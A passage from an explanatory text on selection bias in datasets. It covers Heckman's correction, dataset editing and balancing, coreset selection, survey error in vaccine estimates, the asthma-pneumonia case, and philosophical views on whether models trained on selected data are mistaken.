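Weighting fails when an unmeasured factor influences both selection and the outcome. The economist James Heckman proposed a method for this situation in *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (1979). It uses two equations, one for selection and one for the outcome:

a person is selected if αZ + d > 0

Y = β₀ + β₁X + e, which the researcher sees only for selected people

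Z and X are recorded variables, while d and e stand for everything unrecorded that affects selection and the outcome. The method assumes that d and e are jointly normal, and it allows them to be correlated. The average outcome among selected people is then:

average Y = β₀ + β₁X + cλ

Here λ is the average value of d among selected people with the same Z, as in the earlier calculation for documents above a threshold. c measures how strongly the unrecorded factors link selection to the outcome. Heckman treats selection bias as the error of leaving the term cλ out of the regression. The correction first fits a model of selection to calculate λ for each person, then adds λ to an ordinary regression as an extra variable.

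A researcher wants to know how much a degree adds to the hourly wage people could earn, but only has wages for people with jobs. Half of those without a degree work, so their λ is about 0.80, and 90% of those with a degree work, so their λ is about 0.20. Suppose c is £5. It is positive because unrecorded advantages such as motivation raise both wages and the chance of having a job. Among people without a degree, those who work then earn about £4 more on average than the whole group could earn. Among people with a degree, the difference is about £1. If a degree really adds £8, the average wage gap between workers with and without a degree is about £5.

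The researcher cannot find c from these wages alone, since a degree that adds £5 with c equal to zero would produce the same figures. Finding c requires a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. Suppose some towns offer free childcare, which helps people take jobs without changing the wages they could earn. In those towns, 80% of people without a degree work, so their λ is 0.35, and those who work earn £1.75 more than the group could earn on average. In other towns, they earn £3.99 more. Dividing the £2.24 difference in wages by the difference in λ of about 0.45 gives a c of £5.

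If X takes many values, software can produce an estimate without such a variable, because λ follows a curve while the model treats the effect of X as a straight line. But *Is the Magic Still There?* (Bushway, Johnson and Slocum, 2007) explains that the curve is almost straight except at extreme values, so the regression has trouble separating λ from X. In two studies the paper cites, λ had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the severity of the crime, and the researchers could estimate their models only by leaving severity out of the equation for sentence length.

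Many researchers have used Heckman's method without a valid variable for the selection equation. Bushway and colleagues found potentially valid ones in only four of 25 articles in the journal *Criminology*. In *Misaccounting for endogeneity*, Wolfolds and Siegel (2019) report that 54 of 165 papers in leading business strategy and organisation journals claimed to have one. Their simulations show that without such a variable, ordinary regression does better than Heckman's method if the unrecorded factors are not normally distributed. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, similarly recommends ordinary regression on the selected cases when λ is closely correlated with the other variables.

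Researchers often argue that selection is not a problem because the correction does not change their results. Bushway and colleagues object that this argument assumes the correction was valid. The correction's second step is a linear regression, so it does not carry over directly to yes/no outcomes, which most classifiers predict.

### Editing examples

Someone correcting a text dataset rarely knows which sentences annotators discarded or why, so a common alternative is to have people make small changes to existing examples and label the results. Gardner and colleagues analyse when this removes a link between a word and a label. They define a word's *edit sensitivity* as the share of edited examples containing it in which the edit changed the label. Under their assumptions, edits to a biased dataset remove the link if this share is one half.

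Suppose 100 yes/no questions contain a certain word and 80 of them have the answer yes. Annotators keep the word but change something else in each question. If this changes half of the yes answers and half of the no answers, 40 questions stay yes and 10 become yes, for a total of 50. If it changes only a tenth of each group, 74 are yes. If it changes every answer, 20 are yes, and the link between the word and the answer is reversed. The only other way to remove the link from biased data is to flip every feature in every example, which would mean adding every missing word.

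Gardner and colleagues examined edited versions of BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, and IMDb, a set of film reviews. In BoolQ, the median edit sensitivity was 0.43. Many words in the original questions were associated with the answer yes, but almost none in the edited questions had a statistically detectable link to the answer. In IMDb, the median was 1.0, and links between words and verdicts were about as common after editing as before. This is probably because people reversing a review's verdict replace "wonderful" with "dreadful" in one review and do the opposite in another, so "wonderful" still appears mostly in praise.

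The result assumes that the word's presence, the choice of which words to change and the change of label are all independent. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that human edits cannot meet this condition, and present the one-half rule as a guideline. They recommend running the word-by-word test on the edited data too, because editors can introduce habits of their own.

### Balancing and filtering

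The simplest way to remove a correlation is to delete examples until it is gone. A researcher with 1,000 cases from population A's dataset could keep the 50 with neither trait and 50 from each of the other three groups, which would make the odds ratio 1. This has the same effect as weighting, but it leaves only 200 cases, and weighting kept the equivalent of 530. If the data came from population B, deleting examples would erase a real relation.

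*When More is Less* (2023) tested this kind of balancing on merged hospital data by removing cases until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. Balancing often improved accuracy for the patient group on which the model did worst, but not always. It helped more consistently when the researchers kept the dataset size fixed, so part of the problem was the loss of data.

Filters usually don't require anyone to name the unwanted feature. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) sort examples by how a model's predictions change during training. *Confidence* is the average probability the model gives to the correct label, and *variability* is how much this probability fluctuates. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, and are the most common kind according to *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021). Ambiguous examples,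 whose probabilities fluctuate, contribute most to accuracy, while the hardest examples often have wrong labels. When Gardner and colleagues kept only SNLI's ambiguous examples, far fewer words had a detectable link to a label than in a random subset of the same size.

Every filter is itself a selection rule and can create new correlations. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain "sleeping" and 88 of them are contradictions. A classifier that sees only this word will answer "contradiction" every time. If a researcher deletes the examples it gets right, 12 remain, none of them contradictions, so the word now predicts that a hypothesis is not a contradiction. A second round with a retrained classifier would delete those 12 too. Gardner and colleagues warn that filtering could effectively remove words such as "nobody" from the data.

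Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing cannot succeed completely. In a training set of four phrases, "very good" and "not bad" could be labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model could still memorise "very good" as positive and misjudge "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but every pair would then occur equally often with the right and wrong labels, so the model could not learn what the phrases mean. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing to learn.

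Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that complete balancing would be undesirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and readers assume this unless the text suggests otherwise. A model trained on data without this tendency would lack a sensible default. They accept that balancing removes some misleading correlations and can improve generalisation. Their objection is strongest against attempts to reduce every correlation to zero. Weighting by true selection probabilities would keep the link between gifts and happiness, because it exists in the population.

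### Choosing a smaller training set

Developers also select subsets of their data to save computation. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this selection on ten datasets with known misleading features. In one of them, Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The researchers measured the trained classifier's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, such as waterbirds on land.

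One of their scores, EL2N, measures how far a model's predictions are from the correct label. In one dataset, they calculated the ratio of how common a background object was with its associated label to how common it was overall, where 1 means no association. The ratio was 1.92 in a random tenth of the data, 2.0 in the easiest tenth and 1.54 in the hardest. In easy examples, the misleading feature tends to agree with the label. Selecting images by how typical they look barely changed the ratio.

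The table shows worst-group accuracy on five of the ten datasets after training on 40% of the data. The balanced subsets contain equal numbers of examples from each group as far as the data allow, so the researchers needed to know the misleading feature for every example.

| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Random, balanced by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
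| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |
| CelebA (hair) | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

Training on the hardest examples gave better results than training on random ones on six of the ten datasets, the same on one and worse on three, so a weaker correlation in the training data did not always produce a better model. In very small subsets, choosing the hardest examples often failed badly, even though the correlation was weakest there. When the researchers balanced the groups and then took the hardest examples within each, the models did no better than with random examples from each group, and sometimes worse. The hardest examples include mislabelled and very unusual ones, which may explain this.

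### Training methods that suppress easy features

Some researchers left the selected dataset as it was and tried to stop the model from using the correlation. In *Latent Adversarial Debiasing*, Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey (2020) proposed an early method aimed explicitly at collider bias. Their example is a set of photographs in which dogs are mostly outdoors and cats mostly indoors because of when people choose to take pictures. They argued that neural networks rely on the background in such data because it is easier to learn.

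To demonstrate this, they changed one pixel in each image of a handwritten digit so that the pixel's position revealed the digit. After about 230 training steps, the pixel had more influence on learning than the rest of the image. The network did no better than chance on normal images.

One correction first trains a network to compress images into codes and reconstruct the images from them. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from the codes, and the correction relies on this classifier picking up the easy, misleading signal. The correction then alters each code until the small classifier is as uncertain as possible about the label, and the network turns the altered code back into an image. The final classifier trains on these altered images with the original labels.

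They tested this on digits whose background colour always matched the label in training but varied at random in the test. An ordinary network got 0% right, and theirs got 98.8%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they added a different type of image distortion to each category, and accuracy rose from 12% to 40%. The method assumes that the misleading signal is easier to learn than the true one. If the true signal were easier, the method would remove that instead. Even with coloured digits, altering the images sometimes changed the digits' shapes, particularly those of the nines.

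Later methods mostly went back to adjusting the examples. Dharmasiri and colleagues describe several that use a model's errors to guess which examples go against the misleading feature, then give those examples more weight or build balanced groups from them. Their results suggest that this is not enough if the chosen examples are also the hardest. They also report that simple balancing is competitive with more complicated methods when group labels are available.

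### A random sample from outside the filter

Instead of correcting a selected dataset, researchers can collect a random sample. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of COVID-19 vaccinations. By mid-May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high, and a panel with about 1,000 responses was off by 4.2 points.

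They explain this with an exact formula for the error of an average:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the number of responses, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which is 0.5 if half of the people are vaccinated. ρ is the correlation between giving a response and being vaccinated. With 255 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32. A correlation of 0.01 therefore produces an error of 16 percentage points, the typical error of a random sample of ten people. Bradley and colleagues estimate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

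Weighting had not solved the problem. The Facebook survey's weights left out education, and 21% of its weighted respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of adults. But the Census Bureau survey was weighted by education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Comparisons between states were also poor. The Facebook survey's ranking of states had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking in March, though this improved to 0.78 by May. The larger survey was also less accurate in India, where *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37 points in a survey with about 25,000 responses and 14 points in one with about 2,700.

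Random samples cost more per case. The organisers of the more accurate American panel recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. In medicine, a random sample may require an invasive test for people who would not otherwise have had one, as in Froelicher's study. People can also refuse to take part, which makes the sample less random.

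Correcting for selection is much easier when software does the selecting. Suppose a filter keeps 1 million of 10 million documents. The developer could also keep a random 1% of the rejected documents, which adds 90,000, and give each of those a weight of 100. Every document then has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so the weights are exact even if nobody understands why the filter rejects certain documents. By the approximation used earlier, the combined data are worth about 111,000 random documents for estimating a quantity in the whole collection.

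A small random sample is less useful for studying rare cases. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people will contain about one patient, while a hospital may have hundreds. The researcher can keep the hospital data and use the random sample to estimate the selection probabilities, as van Alten and colleagues did with the census. They advise designers of future biobanks to record characteristics that also appear in a representative source.

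## Whether a model that learns the collection process is mistaken

With enough selected data, a model learns the correct value of P(Y | X, S=1), although the corrections in the previous section assume that the model is wrong. McMilin illustrates the difficulty with two questions. If someone asks for the gender of a random person born in 1801, no guess is better than a coin toss, because birth year is unrelated to gender. If someone asks for the gender of a person born in 1801 on a random Wikipedia page, a man is the better guess, because fewer women of that period received the recognition that leads to a biography.

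Suppose, as in the earlier example of people born in 1850, that men are ten times as likely as women to have a biography. A model trained on biographies will then learn that 91% of these people were men, which is correct for those who have biographies but wrong for everyone born that year.

### Predicting the next case from the same source

Language models are usually trained with a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. On the biographies in this example, a model that always gives men a probability of 91% has an average penalty of 0.44 bits per person, while one that gives each gender 50% has a penalty of 1 bit. The model with the correct figure for the population is therefore worse at predicting the biographies.

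Zheng and colleagues criticise earlier research for treating selection only as a bias to remove, and regard it as part of how data arise. This is persuasive for music, their main example, because the population of interest consists entirely of the combinations of notes that composers kept, so a model of melodies shouldn't give equal weight to the ones they rejected.

Their argument doesn't excuse every such model, because a model can predict well and still misdescribe where a correlation comes from. They imagine a dataset that includes only days when an earlier stock return and a later price both exceeded a threshold. An analyst who overlooks this rule might conclude that the return influences the price. (The example needs a slightly different rule, such as a threshold on the sum of the two, because independent quantities that must each pass their own threshold stay independent.) An analyst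 who only wants to predict the later price on days in the dataset can ignore where the correlation comes from, but a trader who buys shares to raise the earlier return, hoping the later price will follow, will lose money.

The astronomer Arthur Eddington applied a similar idea to physics in lectures at Cambridge in 1938. In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), he imagines a scientist who studies sea life by casting a net and concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that plenty of smaller creatures slip through the net. The scientist replies that "what my net can't catch isn't fish," meaning that anything the net cannot catch lies outside the subject.

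According to Eddington, the onlooker is talking about all the fish in the sea, while the scientist is talking only about the catchable ones. The rule about length is true of those, but a more tactful onlooker points out that the scientist could have reached it more easily by examining the net. Nothing in the net guarantees the rule about gills, so the next catch could refute it.

The earlier calculations from selection probabilities follow the tactful onlooker's advice to examine the net. Suppose a net lets a fish escape only if it is both short and smooth, because spines catch in the mesh. Every short fish in the catch will then have spines, whatever lives in the sea. This is the same rule as keeping every item with at least one of two traits, here being long and having spines. The size of the correlation depends on how common short fish and spiny fish are in the sea, as well as on the net.

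The philosopher C. D. Broad added the missing condition to the rule. His version, in *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science*, begins "No fish that I can catch will ever be smaller than", followed by the length. Broad explains that a law of this kind has no exceptions, because it does not apply when its conditions fail to hold. On this view, a model that fails on data from another source has not made a false prediction, because somebody used it outside its conditions.

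This defence works less well for most datasets than for physics. Eddington compared small fish to facts that no observation could ever verify, and called the first onlooker a metaphysician. But the cases missing from a dataset can often be observed in another way. Birth registers record people who never had a biography, and a hospital can test a random sample of the patients it would normally leave untested. A developer may still define the subject as the selected cases, but then has to give up using the model for any others.

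### A target that the labels do not record

Geirhos and colleagues judge a model by whether it learned the solution its designers intended, which was to recognise shapes in their pictures of stars and moons. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set, and that developers usually have an ideal function in mind but cannot define it precisely. Without a definition, there may be no clear answer to whether the model has found that function.

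Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that doctors tend to want predictions about a situation that never occurred. Medical researchers usually judge a model's accuracy by how well it reproduces the labels in a reliable, representative test set, which Tal argues often measures the wrong thing. For example, a model for skin cancer may learn to predict biopsy results. Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so the data may contain too few of their early cancers. Doctors want to know what the diagnosis would have been if the diagnostic process had worked equally well for everyone. Tal calls the gap between the variable decision makers have in mind and the one the labels record *target specification bias*.

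Tal argues that even perfectly collected labels are only stand-ins for what people want to predict, so a model that fits the real world, as machine learning aims to do, is not necessarily accurate. Tal compares this to timekeeping. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can provide. Over a dozen atomic clocks approximate it, each with its own small errors. When metrologists, who study measurement, calibrate an ordinary clock against one of these, they account for the atomic clock's estimated error, which the ordinary clock would otherwise inherit.

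By the same reasoning, a developer who tests a model on selected cases should report its accuracy together with an estimate of how much those cases differ from the population. This estimate is harder to make than the one for clocks, because metrologists can change the density of the caesium atoms and measure what happens, while a developer can seldom change how a hospital admits patients.

Tal treats an unrepresentative sample as a form of label bias, separate from target specification bias, which would remain even if the dataset were a perfect random sample of the population. A researcher can therefore remove every correlation that exists only in the dataset and still have a model that predicts the wrong target.

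### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example comes from a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's methods produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so they usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than others.

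The most accurate model in the project was a neural network. The researchers assumed it had learned the same pattern, and they decided not to use the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more transparent model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. It also associated asthma with a lower risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for similar reasons.

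Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die under existing care, compared with 11% of those without asthma, and that 20% of those with asthma would die if doctors sent them home. The model's prediction of 5% is correct, and a random sample of all pneumonia patients would confirm it. Caruana (2017) notes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that an insurer setting prices should use this pattern. But a hospital that used it to send patients with asthma home would raise their death rate to 20%, making the model's prediction false.

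This differs from the Wikipedia example, in which the model's figure is false for the population from the start. Weighting the biographies by the inverse of their selection probabilities would correct that figure, but it would not help the hospital, because the asthma correlation exists in the population. The hospital needs to know the risk under a particular treatment, which it can estimate from records of existing care only if some similar patients with asthma went without intensive care.

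Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term from the transparent model or changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Doctors know which way to change the term, but not by how much. The 2015 paper also lists removing the asthma feature as a possible repair for the neural network, but Caruana later states that removing such variables cannot solve the problem. His later view seems right, because the dataset also records wheezing, which could partly reveal who has asthma.

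Selection may have contributed to the asthma pattern too. Caruana mentions that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek care sooner. Some may seek care for mild infections when other people would stay at home. Suppose 1,000 people with asthma and 1,000 without it catch pneumonia, and half of each group have mild cases. With or without asthma, 2% of people with mild cases and 20% of people with severe cases die. The dataset includes all the severe cases and all the mild cases with asthma, but only a fifth of the mild cases without asthma. The death rate in the dataset is then 110 out of 1,000 (11%) for patients with asthma and 102 out of 600 (17%) for the rest. In this example the correlation is collider bias, because asthma and severity both affect who enters the dataset. We cannot tell from the death records alone how much of the real pattern came from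 treatment and how much from selection.

### Patterns that come from the instrument

The philosopher Buckner (2020) argues in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* that some patterns are neither errors nor features of the thing under study. His examples are image classifiers that respond to details people cannot see or make sense of. Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network misclassified them, then trained a second network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The second network classified ordinary images correctly, so the details must carry real information about what the images show.

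Buckner warns against concluding that such details are properties of the objects, because they may be *artefacts*, systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. One example is the Doppler effect. A train's horn sounds higher as the train approaches and lower as it moves away, so a naive listener may conclude that the horn itself changes pitch. Someone who understands the effect can use it to measure the train's speed. If the horn's pitch is 400 hertz and a person beside the track hears 444, the train is approaching at about a tenth of the speed of sound.

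A dataset-only correlation can be useful in the same way if we count the collection process as part of the instrument. Among biographies of people born in 1850, 9% are of women. Someone who knows that women were about half of the population can infer that men were ten times as likely to receive a biography. The known population plays the part of the horn's true pitch, and taking 9% for women's share of the population would be the naive listener's mistake. For people born in 1950, the same calculation gives a factor of two, so the change in the correlation over time measures a change in who got recorded.

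Whether a pattern counts as an artefact may also depend on what it is used for, as Buckner shows with the Gibbs phenomenon. When engineers add up smooth waves to approximate a signal that jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots near the jump. In a heart recording, the overshoot could help locate the parts of each beat, but it would give someone calibrating a pacemaker the wrong voltage.

Buckner suggests applying many different machine learning methods to the same data, since a feature that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artefact of one method. This check would not detect an artefact of selection, because every method would find the same correlation in the data they share. To detect one, the researcher would have to vary how the data are collected.

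### Who drops the condition

These positions conflict less if each claim includes its scope. In the dataset from population A in the section on testing, 64% of the cases with X have Y, and 83% of those without X. Both figures are correct as values of P(Y | X, S=1). The error is to drop the condition S=1 and treat them as values of P(Y | X), which is 50% with or without X.

McMilin describes how a model can miss the condition S=1. People know both Wikipedia and the world outside it, so they can notice that the relation between date and gender differs between the two. In a dataset where every case has S=1, S never varies, so the data can't reveal the condition, and a model trained only on such data learns the relation as if it held without restriction. This is a fair description of a model with no input for S. Whether the learned relation amounts to a false claim about the population depends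 on what the model's output is for and who uses it.

A classifier scores whatever cases people give it. The heart models that Schubert and colleagues tested ranked catheterised patients reasonably well. If a hospital runs such a model on everyone with chest pain, the hospital is ignoring the restriction to catheterised patients. If the developer advertised the model's accuracy without mentioning that restriction, the developer ignored it before the hospital did.

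If a user asks a generative model for 100 Wikipedia-style biographies of people born in 1850 and 91 are about men, the output imitates Wikipedia faithfully. The same proportion would be wrong if the user had asked for 100 ordinary villagers born in 1850. That user asked about the population and left nothing out, so the fault lies with the system or with the developer who offered it for such requests.

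Other requests don't make clear which population the user means. Bell and Wang mention text-to-image models that mostly show women for "nurse" and men for "CEO". Most nurses are women and most heads of large American companies are men, so the images may be accurate about the present. But a user may want pictures of a more equal workplace, and no sampling method can determine which of the two the images should show.

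A system that makes assertions can be wrong regardless of how anyone uses it. The sentence "Most people born in 1850 were men" is false, but adding "with a Wikipedia biography" makes it true in this example. A system that omits this condition has made a false statement. Broad's version of the fish rule contains the same kind of correction.

McMilin's experiments do not show that the models would have made such a claim, because a model filling in a blank is predicting what a writer wrote. A model trained on both biographies and population statistics could favour "he" in a sentence set in 1850 and still answer correctly that about half of people alive then were women. To find out, a tester would have to ask the model about the population directly.

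### Whether the model represents the population

Philosophers of science also ask whether a machine learning model represents anything beyond its data. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) describe machine learning as putting predictive performance ahead of accurate representation, so what a model captures about the world matters only to the extent that it improves predictions. This seems to favour the view that a model of selected data is not mistaken, but they also hold that good performance under training conditions is not enough. They call something *robust* if it stays stable, within a stated tolerance, when something else changes within a stated range.

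Their definition allows us to evaluate a model without determining what its developer intended. If the requirement is that AUC fall by no more than 0.05 when the hospital changes, the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained fails, because its AUC fell by more than 0.10 in Indiana. If the hospital stays the same, the requirement does not apply.

In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan rejects the assumption that a model has to resemble something to represent it. Sullivan discusses the philosopher James Nguyen's comparison of an ordinary photograph of Barack Obama with one in inverted colours. The second looks less like Obama, but someone who knows that the colours are inverted can draw the same conclusions from it, because they have the right function for turning facts about the picture into claims about the person.

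For selected data, the selection probabilities can provide this function. In the earlier example of a balanced medical dataset, the function divides the odds by 99. The model represents the clinic's patients correctly once this function is applied, but a reader who omits it will greatly overestimate the risk.

The two populations with identical datasets show why this function matters. Matching training runs on the two datasets would produce the same model, with identical parameters. Users can take its probabilities at face value for population B but must adjust them for population A. Users therefore cannot tell from the model alone which population it represents.

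Sullivan expects most machine learning models in science to show only how a phenomenon might work until outside evidence connects the model to the phenomenon. Similarly, a correlation in selected data shows only a relationship that might exist in the population until outside evidence connects the two.

### Counting the bits

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern in data is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. This test makes no reference to causes or intentions. It applies directly to a correlation, because we can calculate how many bits the correlation saves.

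The most efficient code for a set of cases uses log₂(1/p) bits for a kind of case with frequency p, so common cases get short codes. The table compares two codes for the dataset from population A. The first encodes X and Y separately, using the fact that each occurs in 70% of cases. The second encodes them together, which lets it use their correlation.

| Traits | Share of dataset | Bits, traits encoded separately | Bits, traits encoded together |
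|---|---|---|---|
| Both X and Y | 0.45 | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| Only X | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| Only Y | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 3.47 | 4.32 |
| Average | | 1.763 | 1.734 |

Using the correlation saves about 0.028 bits per case, or 280 bits for 10,000 cases. The second code also has to include the strength of the correlation, which by a standard approximation takes half of log₂ n bits for n cases, or about 7 bits for 10,000. Using the correlation starts to save space overall at roughly 125 cases.

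By Dennett's test, the correlation is a real pattern in the dataset, not an illusion. But the test depends only on the data to be compressed, and the dataset from population B, in which the traits really are related, contains the same data. The correlation therefore shortens the description of both datasets by the same amount.

The result changes if the description must also cover data from a second selection rule. Suppose the researcher adds a random sample of 10,000 cases from the same population. If the population is B, the sample has the same frequencies as the dataset, so one number for the correlation describes both and the saving doubles to about 560 bits. If it is A, the traits are unrelated in the sample and each occurs in half of the cases. Describing the sample with the old odds ratio of 0.36, and the correct 50% for each trait, takes about 0.047 bits more per case than treating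 the traits as unrelated. This adds about 470 bits in total, more than the 280 saved on the first dataset.

For population A, the shorter description uses the correlation for the first dataset but not for the sample. The correlation is still real in Dennett's sense, but the description now has to specify where it holds. For population B, the description needs no such restriction. Compressing both sources therefore restores the condition that one source alone could not reveal.

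This argument works only if the two datasets have different selection rules, because a second dataset with the same rule would fit the old correlation equally well in both populations. Even with different rules, if the datasets disagree, the compression doesn't show why, since the second sample might come from a population in which the traits are related differently. Researchers still have to know how they collected the second sample.

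The same arithmetic applies to a model trained on several sources. If a developer mixes the two datasets from population A in equal parts and removes any sign of their origin, the odds ratio in the mixture is 0.84, which matches neither dataset. A model that can tell where each case comes from can use the right frequencies for each source and save a further 0.073 bits per case. Training therefore favours models that identify the source whenever the input reveals it. This helps to explain why the X-ray network learned to recognise hospitals, and identifying the source could also help a language model keep biographies apart from population statistics.

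### What "spurious" leaves open

Many researchers would call all these correlations spurious, but they use the word in several senses. Bell and Wang reviewed 200 machine learning papers and analysed 65 of them closely. They write that in statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal correlation that arises from coincidence or a third variable. This definition does not mention selection, although selection also produces non-causal correlations. Machine learning researchers mostly use other criteria, calling a correlation spurious if it is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalise, differs from what a person would use, or causes harm.

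These criteria can disagree about the same correlation. The link between birth date and gender is relevant to guessing the subject of a biography, and McMilin assumes that a sensible person would use it for this. It doesn't generalise to everyone born in a given year, and a system that applied it to them could cause harm. The link between asthma and survival might generalise to any hospital with similar care, but doctors would not use it to decide whom to send home, because that would endanger patients.

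A correlation can also be harmful even if it holds in the population. Bell and Wang give the example of online abuse, which often targets minority groups, so mentions of these groups are correlated with abusive posts. A filter that relies on this correlation will remove harmless posts that contain words such as "gay". A random sample of posts would not solve the problem, because it would contain the same correlation.

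Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and mostly reflects what developers or users intend. They are right that someone must choose the task and the population. As they observe, every correlation would be spurious if it had to hold in every possible distribution. But once a developer has chosen a population, their intentions don't affect whether the correlation holds there. In population A, the odds ratio between X and Y is 1, and a developer who expects it to be 0.36 is wrong.
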